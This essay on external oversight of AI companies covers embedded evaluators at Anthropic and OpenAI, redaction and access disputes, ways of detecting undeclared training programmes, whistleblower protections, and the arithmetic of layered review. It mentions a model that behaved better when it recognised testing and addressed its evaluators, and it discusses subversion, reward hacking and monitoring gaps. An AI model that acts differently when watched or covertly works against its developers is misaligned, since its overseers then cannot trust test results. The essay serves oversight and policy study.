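An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to that of the developer's own staff. One reason to want this is that tests before release come late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives others. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, and nobody can find out by questioning the model whether, for example, the company's monitoring covers every internal use.

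Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When Apollo examined Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors. But it also wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", and its greater awareness of being tested made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. Someone inside Google could look at the model's behaviour during ordinary use, when it had less reason to suspect a test.

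In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, who would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic was the first to start giving this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive it. Anthropic's explanation is that it cannot publish all its safety information, because some could help malicious actors or competitors, but it can show that information to people who will publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and offices.

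OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory), and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). The Apollo team also has six members, which makes it a convenient comparison.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" use of internal tools and systems | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, within limits now in dispute |
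| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| What staff tell the evaluators | The same redaction right applies, since private conversations are non-public | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
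| Power to stop training or internal use | None | None |

#### Conversations and unreleased models

To illustrate the rule about conversations, suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the logs and publish what it finds. If the logs are missing or outside its access, it has to ask OpenAI for an *attestation*, a formal statement that the engineer's account is true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can report a refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

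Such a rule is defensible because engineers can be wrong, and they may talk more freely if a stray remark won't appear in a public report. But much of what an evaluator learns by working in the building comes from informal remarks. Horowitz's investigators learned much about the Carter Page applications from interviews, and the FBI could not keep an answer out of the report by declining to confirm it.

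Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. They will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, a restriction that matters even more for closed programmes. The public will therefore learn from this assessment only about systems it can already use.

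Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement. Transluce cannot stop anything, but the committee can halt a release, and it will not have to rely on OpenAI's management to learn what Transluce found. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. But if the committee does not act on a bad result about an internal model, outsiders will probably not hear of it.

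#### The dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo's job at OpenAI is to investigate *subversion*, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. It is supposed to assess four claims:

- that training did not reward subversion;
- that strong tests do not bring it out;
- that models have not attempted it during internal use;
- that the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

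The third claim requires very broad access. If one internal run in 100,000 contained an attempt at subversion, Apollo would need to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Software can do much of the reading, but the runs must come at random from all of OpenAI's internal work, and a larger sample does not help if OpenAI picks the runs.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo", and said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said more generally that the company had acted on safety as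 well as talked about it. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) includes both replies and a memo from the nonprofit Nightingale, which thinks the access is too limited to assess the claims.

If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could assess part of the first claim and hardly any of the third. OpenAI could still widen the access, since Chen used the word "initial" and the two sides are still talking. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo knew it was accepting a compromise, having said earlier that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

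Whatever the outcome of that dispute, OpenAI's first phase does not deliver what Altman pledged in September. Mowshowitz makes this criticism but welcomes the pilots, because they are voluntary and the partners are credible. OpenAI says the pilots fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord. He thinks this is plausible, but the accord asked for less than Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects broader access in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

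METR's assignment at OpenAI seems less constrained within its subject. METR will set its own priorities, within agreed limits, as it looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. But the assignment covers only one training run, and most of what a company does with its models happens after training.

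### What can soften a finding

Financial pressure on evaluators is the easiest kind to remove. Transluce and its staff accept no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for the computing, equipment and workspace they need. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. Anthropic likewise thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

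But Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture has a large business helping companies adopt Claude. A critical report could hurt that business. Accenture may do excellent work, but Enron paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and that precedent is a reason to want another firm's opinion as well.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI will mainly be for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but counting Goodfire as an independent check would be misleading.

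#### Continued access

An evaluator that takes no money can still fear losing its access. METR has admitted that its need for good relationships with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic's employees, and because Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

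Gyges wrote a month before METR's team began work, and the reviews published since then are less deferential than a reader of the essay might expect. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside large banks, but those supervisors work for a government that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

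Even that power does not guarantee independence. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervisors working inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. A 2009 report on what had gone wrong, which the New York Fed requested from Columbia finance professor David Beim, described supervisors who deferred too readily to the banks and hesitated to raise problems. Regulators can reduce this danger by moving supervisors between banks every few years. That would be hard with AI because few people have the skills, and those who do can move from evaluators to developers, as Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, did when he joined OpenAI.

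Evaluators also need the company's staff to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI accused all three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, reportedly by sharing some with an outside safety organisation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety overseers, they deny acting outside their job mandates and ask for clear rules on working with outside groups. Whoever was right about the dismissals, an engineer who is unsure what the rules allow will probably tell an evaluator as little as possible.

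#### Confidentiality

Redaction rights can weaken a report even when everyone acts in good faith. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

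Protecting commercial secrets is a legitimate aim, but it is unusually restrictive for evidence that AI is speeding up research dangerously. The best such evidence would show where AI helps and by how much, which is what a competitor would most like to know. The more alarming the evidence, the stronger the commercial case for removing it. By contrast, a developer can usually publish the results of tests for whether a model lies to its users without helping anyone build a better model.

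METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. Readers therefore have to accept METR's judgement on a question where experts with the same evidence might disagree. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such opaque judgements are a poor basis for safety standards. An accountant can vouch for secret accounts because accountants broadly agree on how to read them. AI evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make precise claims that an evaluator could verify.

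Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes, as a partial answer, that evaluators test specific safety claims and publish the results. Evidence can refute a claim such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use." This doesn't remove the need for trust, but readers can see what the evaluator was looking for and what would have counted as failure.

#### Publishing the limits

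An evaluator that cannot publish the evidence can still describe the restrictions on its report. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's November assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI.

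These rights make a developer's silence more informative. In the example of the safety scores, developers could hide poor results because outsiders did not know which developers had an innocent reason to say nothing. An evaluator who has seen the confidential evidence can report whether it supports or undermines the published conclusion, so the company gains much less by hiding it.

Notices of this kind are less useful when they are vague. Readers who learn only that OpenAI declined one attestation cannot tell whether the matter was a trivial error or a hidden disaster. But some of Anthropic's redactions were hard for METR to describe without revealing what the company had asked it to remove.

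Transluce will list what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to provide a random sample of internal runs, for example, a regulator or a journalist will know to ask for those records.

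## What overseers can learn without the developer's cooperation

An overseer can request records only from programmes it knows about. Transluce, for example, can ask OpenAI for a sample of internal runs because it knows that such runs exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats checking declared work and finding undeclared work as separate tasks. To check a declared programme, an inspector takes a list of models and examines whether the developer trained, tested and used each one as it claims. To find an undeclared programme, the inspector has to look for work missing from the list, which may be running in a data centre the inspector visits every week or in a building nobody has reported.

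A known developer can also keep a model off the list without breaking any rule. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes an "undisclosed-models loophole" in the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409. It wants the government to require developers to disclose any system that reaches the state of the art on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development. Failing to disclose such a system would then be a violation, but someone would still have to discover it.

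| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Who bought enough chips for a large training run | What the chips are doing, or where resold ones went | Sellers keep records and the United States licenses some exports, but a worldwide register is only a proposal |
| Electricity and cooling | That a site uses as much power as a large data centre | Which models its computers train or run | Utilities hold the data, but a systematic search for hidden AI projects is only a proposal |
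| Satellite images | Construction, power lines and cooling equipment | What happens indoors or underground | Researchers and intelligence agencies use them now |
| Financial records | Large payments without a clear purpose | Work paid for out of a much bigger budget | Ordinary audits exist, but they are not designed to find hidden training |
| Intelligence | Plans, messages and purchases | What a small, careful group keeps to itself | Governments use it now, but outsiders can seldom check the results |
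| Staff | What a project is for and who ordered it | Work that the staff do not know about or will not report | Some legal protection exists, while rewards designed for reports about AI are a proposal |

### Chips, power and buildings

Chips are the easiest part of an AI project to count, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would therefore require about 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

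Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading maker, shipped 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. The run would need about 2 per cent of them, so sales records would have to account for nearly every chip to reveal it. Existing records are far less complete than that. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The high end of that range would be enough for several such runs, though the low end would be too few for one.

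A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require countries to track AI chips. Monitoring the black market would provide extra evidence. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

Inspectors could know where every chip is without knowing what the chips are doing. For declared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the total amount of computing and checking whether the declared jobs account for it. The chips could log their own work, or inspectors could attach devices that record how much power the chips use or what data they exchange. If the measurements in a data centre with 100,000 chips were accurate to within 5 per cent, 5,000 chips could be doing undeclared work, more than the roughly 3,200 needed for a 90-day run at the European threshold. A much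 smaller margin of error might require a device on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Inspectors cannot yet rely on any of this equipment, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around it until the technology improves substantially.

Large amounts of electricity are harder to obtain secretly than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 32,000 would need about 42 megawatts. The same study cites a 2023 estimate that the world had roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Investigators could check that many sites, though there must be more now. But they could learn little from a site's power consumption about what its computers are doing. Baker and colleagues think that broad measurements such as power draw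 might distinguish training a model from serving customers, but that checking whether a developer had obeyed a rule would usually require much finer measurements. A government can also generate its own power, and some aircraft carriers already have reactors that produce more than 32,000 H100s would need.

Satellite images can show a data centre under construction, and infrared images may show the heat it gives off. But Baker and colleagues class these images as supplementary evidence, because a state could disguise a site or build it underground, and because developers are getting better at spreading training over several smaller sites. Hiding a site usually takes more money and more contractors, though, and any of those contractors might reveal it.

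### Money, spies and staff

Financial records are most likely to reveal a secret project when it is large compared with the organisation paying for it. At $2 per chip-hour, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $139 million, which an auditor could hardly miss in the accounts of a small start-up but which is only about 0.2 per cent of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay on its commitments in the year after September 2026. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether spending makes sense for the organisation. For example, it might not make sense for an AI company to claim it had spent $1 billion on weather simulations. Governments are harder to audit in this way because they can put secret spending under uninformative budget headings, as the US Army did when it charged part of the cost of the atomic bomb to "Expediting Production".

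Intelligence agencies can search for a project without anyone's permission. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that arms control treaties since the 1970s have explicitly allowed countries to watch each other this way. But he expects AI research to be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and little else that is visible from outside. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood agencies with noise and disinformation, and concludes that human sources will matter more.

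Intelligence gathering is also a poor substitute for domestic oversight. An agency that learns of a rival's secret project will tell its own government, but has little reason to tell the rival's legislature. For example, what Soviet spies learnt about the Manhattan Project did not help Congress control it. In a democracy, the law also rightly limits how far an agency may spy on the country's own companies.

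The remaining source of information is the people who do the work. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose each of 287 people has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94 per cent. If AI does most of the research and only 30 people know about the project, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

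The calculation is optimistic, because a secret project would choose people who were unlikely to talk, and they would influence one another. Most people who worked for the Manhattan Project did not know what they were making, so they could not reveal it. AI may also replace engineers faster than it replaces the people who build and maintain data centres, who would know about the building but perhaps not what it was for.

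### What an alarm is worth

None of these sources is certain, so an overseer has to decide how much to believe them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has an undeclared programme, and that in any year the sources raise an alarm about 70 per cent of countries that have one and 5 per cent of countries that do not.

Of 1,000 such countries, 100 would have a programme, and 70 of those would set off an alarm. Of the other 900, 45 would set off a false alarm. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a programme from 10 per cent to 70 / (70 + 45), or about 61 per cent. Of the 885 countries with no alarm that year, 30 would have a programme, or about 3.4 per cent.

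An alarm of this quality would justify an inspection but not an accusation, since about two in five alarms would be false. Further clean years may add little reassurance, since a programme that the sources missed because it was underground is still underground the next year. If each year were an independent test, two clean years would cut the chance of a secret programme to about 1.1 per cent. But if the sources can never find 30 per cent of programmes and always find the rest, the chance after two clean years is about 3.6 per cent, roughly the same as after one.

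Detection gets harder as training requires less computing. According to RAND, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold improvement each year. The table shows how a project to reach today's 10²⁶ level would shrink at that rate and at the sixfold rate used earlier, using the same chips for the same 90 days.

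| Years from now | Chips, threefold rate | Power, threefold rate | Chips, sixfold rate | Power, sixfold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 42 MW | 32,000 | 42 MW |
| 1 | 11,000 | 14 MW | 5,400 | 7 MW |
| 2 | 3,600 | 4.6 MW | 890 | 1.2 MW |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1.5 MW | 150 | 0.2 MW |

The project's power use would fall below 10 megawatts after about 16 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one. Newer chips, which do more work for the same power, would shorten both periods. If the yearly chance of detection fell from 70 to 30 per cent as a result, an alarm would raise the estimated chance of a programme from 10 per cent to only 40, and a year without an alarm would lower it only to 7.6. If the chance of detection were 10 per cent, the overseer would learn almost nothing from a year without an alarm, which would lower the estimate only to 9.5 per cent.

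The table overstates the difficulty of detecting a secret programme that aims to overtake the leading companies. Such a programme has to keep growing as they do, and it may also need many chips to run the AI systems that do its research. Scher does report that about half of the algorithmic innovations in one study needed computing equivalent to fewer than eight H100s, which he considers effectively undetectable. But he adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer needs far more computing to learn which are useful.

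### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Nuclear inspectors learnt in Iraq how much a system of declarations can miss. Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About twice a year, the agency's inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, counted the reactor fuel and checked their count against Iraq's records.

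After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium, which means increasing the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Its main method used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes. The United States had used the same technique in the Manhattan Project but abandoned it soon afterwards as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. Iraq built an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and did some of the research at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings that inspectors visited.

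IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons work because their agreement with Iraq concentrated on declared material and limited routine visits to agreed points in declared buildings. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site, and it had no evidence to support a request. In November 1990, while Iraq was occupying Kuwait, inspectors checked the fuel at Tuwaitha and found it all there, although Iraq had already begun a crash effort to turn it into a bomb.

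Foreign intelligence services also missed most of the programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later found more than 20. They were able to find them because the United Nations Security Council made access to almost anywhere in Iraq a condition of the ceasefire. Even then they needed help from an Iraqi engineer who defected and described the magnets to American officials. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment away and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July, and documents that inspectors seized in September revealed the plans for a weapon.

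In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A country that accepts it has to declare far more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours'. They can also swab surfaces for particles left by enrichment, which are very hard to clean away. In Iraq, these rules would have let inspectors enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha, but the plant at Tarmiya would still have been hard to find unless somebody gave them a reason to look there.

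More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but a country that wants to hide a programme can refuse it or stop applying it, as Iran did in 2021. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learnt of violations from national intelligence agencies. Those agencies can also be badly wrong, so inspections can be as valuable for dismissing false alarms as for confirming violations. In 2002 the American and British governments claimed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of this. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and their own search afterwards showed that the inspectors had been right.

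An AI inspectorate could copy the wider declarations and the short-notice visits, but it would have nothing as good as the swab, because a training run leaves its evidence on computers and their owner can erase it. Inspectors would also need the confidence to use their powers. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another, which has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded one. He suggests warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted, which might make a request seem less like an accusation.

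### Whom staff may tell

In Iraq, one engineer revealed information that years of routine inspections had missed. An insider at an AI developer can do the same, but only if they know that something is missing from what the developer has declared. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees see, in confidence, some of their employer's declarations. An engineer who works on four large models and reads a declaration that lists three can then report the discrepancy. They also suggest that inspectors meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government or employer to keep anyone who wanted to talk away from inspectors.

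Potential informants also have to be able to afford to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of valuable shares if they criticised the company. Scher proposes as a model the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The programme would need changes for AI, because 30 per cent of the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $300,000, which could be less than the informant would lose in shares.

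California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to newspapers or private evaluators. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers an undeclared model would have to rely on more general laws.

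Since August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. They can report directly to a public authority, and can go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But this protection does not override national rules on classified information.

People who do classified work have even fewer places to report a concern. An employee or contractor of an American intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency, or the director of national intelligence, then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress. An employee who wants to approach the committees directly must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions for contacting them securely. The official in charge of a secret programme may therefore learn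 of a complaint before any legislator does. Employees who suffer reprisals can complain to inspectors general but ordinarily cannot sue. Telling a journalist, or a private evaluator who lacks clearance, could be a crime even if the danger is serious.

In August 2019 an intelligence officer used the whistleblower channel to the congressional intelligence committees to report President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not pass it on within seven days, because the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". The committees learned of the complaint only because Atkinson told them it existed, and they received it in late September. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. The channel worked, but it depended on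 an official willing to risk his job.

A complaint about AI might also fail to qualify as an urgent concern, a category that covers serious or flagrant problems but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An engineer who reports that a project has hidden a model from Congress has a strong case, but one who reports that a lawful, fully approved project is moving too fast to be safe might be told that this is a policy disagreement.

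### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang is a useful test of these protections, though it did not involve a secret programme. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

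When the three published their letter on 8 October, each also gave an account of being dismissed. Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said he received no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

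Wang's account is different. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Wang she had accessed an executive's email. Wang replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three researchers for speaking up. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company said in an internal memo that it strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which included preserving its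 ability to monitor its models and continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Forlini found that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR, but the phrase "went beyond" implies that at least some of the alleged mishandling concerned an outside evaluator. OpenAI may sincerely believe that the messages Korbak regards as part of his job breached confidentiality. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policy. A company has fair reasons not to publish personnel files, but it could show them to someone independent, such as the foundation's safety committee.

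SB 53 might not have protected the researchers even if everything they say is true. METR is neither a public authority nor a manager at OpenAI, and an engineer who answers an evaluator's questions as assigned work may not legally be reporting a danger. The researchers would have had a much stronger claim if they had sent the same concerns to the attorney general. Few engineers will work through these distinctions before deciding whether to answer a question.

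The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR, but OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors the following month. They also feared that colleagues would stop talking, which is harder to check because there is no record of conversations that never took place. A legislature could reduce the danger by adding approved evaluators to the list of people staff may tell, and by requiring developers to put in writing what may be shared with them. For classified work, the evaluator would need clearance from someone other than the head of the programme.

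## How the institutions can be combined

An engineer who can safely tell an evaluator about a hidden model achieves little unless the evaluator can reach someone with the power to stop the work. Different bodies currently hold the abilities to build, check and stop AI, and Rosenbacke and colleagues find no structure that connects them. Each institution has a serious weakness, but another can often supply what it lacks.

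| Institution | Main weakness | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval body | Sees the evidence that the developer selects | Embedded evaluators who report to it directly |
| Embedded evaluators | Cannot stop anything, and the developer can end their access | An approval body that makes their access a condition of approval |
| Public-interest developer | Nobody outside can overrule its governors | An approval body with a veto |
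| Agency under a president | The president can direct it or dismiss its head | A legislature with its own right to the records |
| Legislature | Works slowly and has few technical staff | Evaluators who can brief it, and a court that can act within days |
| Court | Usually hears one side | A cleared lawyer who argues the other side from the evaluators' records |

Evaluators and approval bodies work especially well together. Anthropic can end METR's access, but if the law made such access a condition of training, a developer that ended it would have to stop training. The approval body would gain advisers who already know the company's systems and can tell it which tests the application left out. For this to work, the approval body has to receive the evaluators' full report, and only the public version should be redacted.

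Some schemes don't include the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework whose central requirement is a pre-release evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. More staff would let the center meet its deadlines but would not give it the power to block a release.

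A public-interest developer is still useful when an approval body can overrule it. Its directors can stop a project because an explanation sounds wrong to them, whereas a regulator usually needs evidence that meets a legal standard. The directors might therefore catch a danger that no rule covers, and the regulator can step in when they give way to pressure.

A legislature can restrain a president who controls the approval body, but briefings alone are not enough. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret surveillance programme. He said he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it, because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the *New York Times* in December 2005. A committee that oversees secret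 AI would need its own security-cleared technical staff and the right to question the evaluators without the president's permission.

### Lessons from Meta's Oversight Board

Meta is one of the few technology companies to have let outsiders overrule it. Its Oversight Board, launched in 2019, can order it to restore or remove a Facebook or Instagram post. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Suzanne Nossel (2026) draws on her experience as a Board member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by her fellow members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that the Board has made more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

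The Oversight Board's binding power is narrow. It could decide what happened to a particular post under Meta's rules, but it could not stop Meta from changing the rules for everyone. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without the Board's input. The OpenAI foundation's safety committee, whose clearest power is over releases, has a similar limit.

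The Board also has trouble getting information. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and sent the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven of them, including some about how its design had affected the visibility of his posts.

The adoption rate of 75 per cent is hard to interpret, because a board that wants a company to listen can recommend what the company would accept anyway. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* argues that the Board has consistently avoided the hardest questions and not provided meaningful measures of its impact. GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* reports that Meta's investment in the Board was dwindling and that Meta had so far declined to let it work with other companies. Such work could presumably have given the Board a second source of income.

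Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up boards with irrevocable funding, whose members serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed by the company only for cause. They criticise the secrecy and one-year terms of Anthropic's trust, and cite Nossel's complaint that nothing enforces the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. These conditions would make a board harder to intimidate, but they don't settle what it may decide. Its remit would need to cover training and internal use, and it would need the power to open a case without a referral from the company. Few companies are likely to give up that much control unless a law requires it.

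### The arithmetic of shared failure

Suppose that three bodies review every request to train or use a model, that a request goes ahead only if all three approve, and that each body misses 20 per cent of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same problem 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to technical safety measures. If each measure fails 1 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that five measures all fail together is one in ten billion.

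Suppose that a common cause makes all three bodies miss a serious problem 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because they rely on the same false log. In the other 90 per cent of cases, their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three miss the problem is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7 per cent, which is 13 times as high as before.

Extra vetoes also block safe work. If three independent bodies each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of safe requests, the chance that at least one refuses a given safe request is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

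| Arrangement | Serious problems missed | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body, no common cause | 20% | 10% |
| Three independent bodies, any of which can refuse | 0.8% | 27% |
| Three bodies with a 10% common cause | 10.7% | 27% |
| Four bodies with the same common cause | 10.1% | 34% |
| Three bodies, one with separate evidence | 2.7% | 27% |
| Three independent bodies, two of which must refuse | 10.4% | 2.8% |

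Adding a fourth body blocks more safe requests and barely reduces the number of missed problems if that body reads the same false log. Giving one of the original three bodies its own evidence works much better. When the common cause makes the other two fail, the third still misses only its usual 20 per cent of problems, so the total share missed is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 2.7 per cent.

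The example slightly exaggerates the effect, because the common cause raises each body's error rate from 20 to 28 per cent. If each body still missed 20 per cent overall, the three together would miss about 10.1 per cent, so the conclusion hardly changes.

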